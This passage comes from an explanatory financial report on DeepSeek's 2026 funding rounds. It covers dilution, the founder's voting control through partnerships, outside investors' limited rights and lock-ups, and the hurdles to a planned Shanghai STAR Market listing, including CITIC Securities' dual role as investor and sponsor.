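To see how much the share price rose, compare the value just after the first round with the value just before the second:

500 billion ÷ 350.9 billion ≈ 1.425, or a rise of about 42.5%

The second post-money valuation is 73% higher than the first, but part of that increase is the 105.5 billion yuan of new cash, not a rise in price. If the first round had valued DeepSeek at 400 billion yuan, the price would have risen by only 25%.

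Most of the increase came within about a month of the first round, which closed on 16 June. By mid-July, DeepSeek was asking new investors for a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, according to 动察Beating. That was 37% above the first-round price. DeepSeek's revenue for January to July was about 475 million yuan, ten times the total for 2025, and by September its annualised revenue had reached about 6.7 billion yuan. Even on the September figure, second-round investors valued the company at about 90 times its annual revenue.

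The new shares reduced every existing holder's percentage by the same proportion:

16.447 million ÷ 19.919 million ≈ 0.826, or a reduction of about 17.4%

An investor could avoid dilution by buying enough of the new shares. Tencent needed to invest about 3.0 billion yuan to keep its percentage and reportedly invested 10 billion, so its total stake rose from about 2.9% to 4.0%. The state AI fund's stake also rose.

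JD.com reportedly invested 3 billion yuan in the first round but does not appear under its own name among the platform's partners. If it bought nothing more, its stake fell from about 0.86% to 0.71% but is worth about 4.3 billion yuan at the second-round price. On the same basis, Korrun's 40 million yuan investment is now worth about 57 million before fees, a paper gain of 17 million. By comparison, Korrun's market value rose by about 810 million yuan in a single day in July.

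## What do the disclosures show about control, rights and exit?

Outside investors own about a quarter of DeepSeek but control less than half a percent of its votes. No filing sets out their other rights in DeepSeek, and press reports describe only some of them. They would most likely sell their stakes through a stock market listing in Shanghai, which DeepSeek reportedly plans for 2027. Even if it lists that year, most of them probably could not sell before late 2029.

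### How does Liang keep the votes?

Before the second-round investors joined, the holding platform had 6,000 yuan in contributions: 5,000 from its general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, and 1,000 from Liang. Liang left the list of direct partners on 17 November, according to 中新经纬's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业* (2026), which cites the official registry. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reported that the new contributions cut Chengce's share from 83.33% to 0.0001%.

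Neither change weakened Liang's control, because Liang holds 99% of Chengce, which runs the platform regardless of how much it contributes. Chengce's share of the platform represents DeepSeek shares worth about 150,000 yuan at the second round's price, but Chengce decides how to vote shares that cost 104.5 billion yuan.

Chengce also runs Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round partnership. Adding the stakes of both partnerships to Liang's direct stake gives, by calculation from the registry:

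25.60% + 17.27% + 7.04% ≈ 49.9% of the votes

Another 49.70% belongs to Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership that owned most of DeepSeek before any outsider invested. If Liang also runs that partnership, as press accounts of "absolute control" imply, Liang controls 99.6% of the votes. The state AI fund has the other 0.39%.

IT之家 gives a much lower figure, an estimate that Liang holds 67.42% of DeepSeek directly and indirectly. This appears to measure ownership rather than votes. In October the venture-capital news site 投资界 reported that three of Liang's colleagues from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he founded, owned about 9.5% of DeepSeek through a company on the founder's side. The second round diluted their share to about 7.8%. Liang's direct stake and Cheng'en's total 75.3%. Without the colleagues' share, that falls to about 67.5%, almost the same as the 67.42% estimate.

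The claim that platform investors have no votes in DeepSeek also comes from the press. 郑 applies it to both rounds without naming a source. The registry supports it, though, because the 31 partners are not shareholders in DeepSeek and only shareholders can vote. A private agreement could still give one of the partners a veto over certain decisions, but the registry would not show that agreement.

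Having their own votes would have given the investors little control. Under China's Company Law, a limited company needs two-thirds of the votes to change its articles, increase its capital or merge. If every outside investor had bought shares directly, together they would hold 24.7%, too little to block any of these decisions. The investors lose more by giving up a shareholder's other legal rights, such as inspecting the company's accounts, calling a meeting with a tenth of the votes or suing directors, which the platform holds but Chengce exercises.

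The state AI fund kept its shareholder rights by investing directly. Reuters' *Chinas DeepSeek closes over US7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, relaying a report by The Information, says the fund has voting rights and is exempt from the first round's lock-up, the period during which investors may not sell. The registry confirms the direct holding but not the exemption, and no report establishes whether the exemption covers the shares the fund bought in the second round. The fund's main advantage is access to meetings and accounts, since its 0.39% stake is too small to sway a vote.

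### What rights did the other investors get?

Most known details of the first-round terms come from The Information's June report, which relied on two people with knowledge of the deal. TrendForce's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* (2026) summarises it in English. Reuters could not verify the report at the time, but July registry entries matched the structure it described, which makes its other details more credible. The only source on board seats is a weaker one, a July commentary by 舒书, who warned that nobody had officially confirmed the terms.

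The table sets out the terms that investors in a private company normally negotiate. It leaves out the state AI fund.

| Term | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | None (press) | None (press, consistent with the registry) |
| Board seats | None (commentary only) | Unknown |
| Information | Privileged financial information (press) | Little material for participants (press) |
| Limits on selling | Five-year lock-up (press) | Three years expected (press) |
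| Protection against dilution | Priority in later rounds (press) | Unknown |
| Redemption | Unknown | Unknown |
| Promised listing date | Unknown | Unknown |

A person familiar with the deal told 杨 that some second-round investors had asked for better terms through their fund managers and learned there was essentially no room to negotiate. Side agreements with small investors are therefore unlikely. Tencent and CATL had more bargaining power, and no public information rules out special terms for them.

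Information was already scarce in the first round and there was no clear exit, so the investor who spoke to 第一财经 stayed out. Those who did invest reportedly gained access to financial information only after they had committed their money.

Priority in later rounds lets an investor avoid dilution by paying for more shares. 杨 reports that first-round institutions got priority in the second round, so DeepSeek appears to have honoured this term. No filing or press report mentions a stronger protection that would give investors extra shares if DeepSeek later sold stock at a lower price.

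A redemption right would force DeepSeek or its founder to buy investors out, usually if the company has not listed by an agreed date. Such rights are common in Chinese venture deals. Andon Health warned in its July notice that it might be unable to exit in time, which suggests it had no dependable redemption right, though such warnings are often routine.

A promised listing date would also have fit poorly with what Liang told investors during the first round. 证券时报's *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* republishes a Yicai report based on a transcript of a meeting that lasted nearly four hours. According to the transcript, which DeepSeek did not confirm, Liang said the company's purpose was not to make money or go public but to do something useful for humanity. He also said DeepSeek should earn only a reasonable profit, and that keeping the team stable was the one interest it could not compromise on.

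### How close is a listing?

By mid-July, a month after the first round closed, DeepSeek was planning a possible Shanghai listing for 2027, according to The Information. On 27 August the magazine Caijing reported that DeepSeek had hired several investment banks and aimed to apply to the STAR Market by the end of 2026.

According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing. 金融界 reported the same day that CITIC Securities had begun due diligence but had not signed a formal tutoring agreement. Tutoring is the stage in which a securities firm prepares a company's managers and internal controls for a public listing, while the regulator's local office supervises.

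According to the tech site 鞭牛士, Reuters' sources said Liang wanted to use the proceeds to offer core researchers more attractive share incentives, because richer companies were poaching staff. That motive fits his concern for the team. In late September DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. On 19 November, 刘 was still reporting market talk of a year-end application.

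That date looks hard to meet. Tutoring normally takes at least three months, so it should have begun by the end of September for DeepSeek to apply by 31 December, and none of these reports mentions that it had. DeepSeek was also still a limited liability company in November and must become a joint-stock company before it applies. However, since 2025 the Shanghai exchange has let some technology companies submit drafts for confidential review, so preparations could be further along than they appear.

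### CITIC Securities' two roles

CITIC Securities' subsidiary holds 7.6522% of the platform. Its look-through stake is:

0.076522 × 0.17265 ≈ 0.0132, or about 1.32% of DeepSeek

If CITIC Securities sponsors the listing, it will have to check and vouch for the application of a company in which it has invested about 8 billion yuan. An unnamed market insider told 腾讯科技, the technology news service of DeepSeek shareholder Tencent, that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing. This is one person's guess, but at 1.5 trillion yuan, CITIC Securities' holding would be worth about 19.8 billion before dilution by new shares. That would be a gain of nearly 12 billion, compared with 0.6 billion from a 1% fee on a 60 billion yuan offering.

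Chinese rules allow a sponsor to own shares in the company it brings to market. Under regulatory guidance from 2021, a sponsor that holds more than 7% of the company together with its main affiliates must review the conflict of interest and disclose it. If disclosure is not enough, an unconnected firm must join as lead sponsor. A 1.32% stake is far below that threshold.

The timing of the investment could be a bigger obstacle. Rules that the Securities Association of China issued in 2016 bar a broker's investment subsidiary from buying into a company once the broker has signed up to prepare its listing or has substantively begun the work. CITIC Securities was doing due diligence by 9 September, and reports that the round was complete did not appear until 22 October. If the subsidiary committed its money in August, when DeepSeek first planned to sign with investors, it was probably in time.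 A later commitment could prevent CITIC Securities from acting as sponsor, unless the September work was due diligence for the investment itself. No report gives the date the subsidiary signed.

A STAR Market sponsor must also buy part of the offering through a subsidiary and hold it for two years. 东方财富网 gives the required share as 2% to 5%. For offerings of 5 billion yuan or more, the exchange's rules have set it at 2%, capped at 1 billion yuan. The rule is meant to make sponsors share the risk of overpricing, but it would add little here because CITIC Securities has already invested eight times that cap, at a lower price.

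### What would a prospectus have to disclose?

A prospectus would fill many of the gaps left by the filings and the registry. Under regulatory guidance issued in 2021, a company must give details of every shareholder that joined in the 12 months before it applied to list, including why the shareholder invested, what price it paid and how the parties set that price. The company must also disclose the new shareholder's ties to directors, other shareholders and the firms working on the listing, and whether it holds shares for someone else. If DeepSeek applies by mid-July 2027, these rules would cover new shareholders from both rounds. The prospectus would also have to disclose CITIC Securities' stake.

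DeepSeek would also have to publish three years of audited accounts, name its main customers and suppliers, and disclose its dealings with related companies such as High-Flyer. It would have to explain in the prospectus who controls it and through which entities, and this would settle who runs Ningbo Cheng'en.

Redemption rights and similar promises would also become public. The regulator generally expects a company to cancel them before applying if the company is a party to them, if they could change who controls it, or if they depend on its market value. Any that remain must appear in the prospectus.

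### When could investors sell?

Caijing reported in August that DeepSeek might shorten the lock-up for second-round investors from five years to three to suit a STAR Market listing, and that first-round investors were negotiating changes to their terms. 动察Beating calculated in October that, if DeepSeek applied to list by the end of the year, second-round investors could sell from 2029 at the earliest and first-round investors from 2031.

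The shorter lock-up may not let second-round investors sell any sooner. Shareholders that join within 12 months before an application must hold their new shares for 36 months from the purchase, whatever their contracts allow.

Another rule could delay them further. A controlling shareholder of a STAR Market company must keep its pre-listing shares for 36 months from the listing date. Because Liang's company runs both investor partnerships, the exchange might apply this rule to their shares too. The table assumes an application by the end of 2026 and a listing on 1 July 2027. If more than one date applies to a holder, it must wait until the latest.

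| Holder | Reported contract term | 36 months from purchase | 36 months from listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-round partnership | June 2031, unless renegotiated | July 2029 | July 2030, if its shares count as Liang's |
| Second-round platform | Late 2029, if three years | November 2029 | July 2030, if its shares count as Liang's |
| State AI fund | None in the first round | July and November 2029 | Does not apply |
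| Liang | None reported | Does not apply | July 2030 |

Liang might have to wait longer to sell. DeepSeek lost about 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026, and the STAR Market restricts sales by the controlling shareholder of a company that is unprofitable when it lists. While the company remains unprofitable, that shareholder cannot sell any shares in the first three full financial years after listing, and can sell no more than 2% of the company in each of the next two.

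Even after the lock-ups end, the investors could not all sell at once. A holder of 5% or more can normally sell at most 1% of a company on the open market and 2% in block trades in any 90 days. The two partnerships would probably share these limits because Chengce runs both. If the offering diluted their combined stake to about 22%, selling all of it would take nearly two years. Chengce would decide when to sell, unless the partnership agreements give investors a say. After a sale, Zhihu would have to wait for the platform to pay Monolith's fund and for the fund to pay its own partners.

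### Protection for research, or risk without recourse?

Supporters of the structure say it keeps investors from pushing DeepSeek towards quick profits. People close to Liang, cited by 陈 (2026) in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, say a strict lock-up attracts only investors who are willing to wait for returns. Many people in China's AI industry also credit R1's success to the fact that DeepSeek had no outside investors. NextFin News' *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026) argues that the terms protect Liang's control and let DeepSeek put research before profit.

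This argument has some merit. Liang told investors that his team was delighted when DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter of its original level, and shareholders with real power might have objected. But DeepSeek has become more commercial without pressure from voting investors. On 17 August it raised peak-hour prices for its V4-Flash model by 200% to 400%, according to Caijing. It had spent about 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in seven months, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025. Spending on that scale means it needs revenue whoever holds the votes, and a listing would add public shareholders and regular financial reports.

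Stronger evidence supports the view that investors carry the risk with little recourse. They cannot replace DeepSeek's management, and if its technology falls behind, their stakes may lose value for years before they can sell. China's partnership law lets limited partners inspect the partnership's books when their own interests are involved, and sue a general partner that harms those interests. But those books may show little beyond the partnership's DeepSeek shares, and a poor business decision by DeepSeek would not normally give investors a claim against Chengce.

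舒书 warns that when the five-year lock-up ends, investors and staff could leave and the valuation could fall, all at the same time. Different lock-up dates for the two rounds would spread out the investors' sales, though the second-round investors, who are the larger group, would probably be free to sell first.

The professional investors knowingly accepted these terms, and at least one other turned the deal down. Most shareholders of the listed companies behind them had no such choice, and Zhihu's shareholders voted before the company had named DeepSeek.
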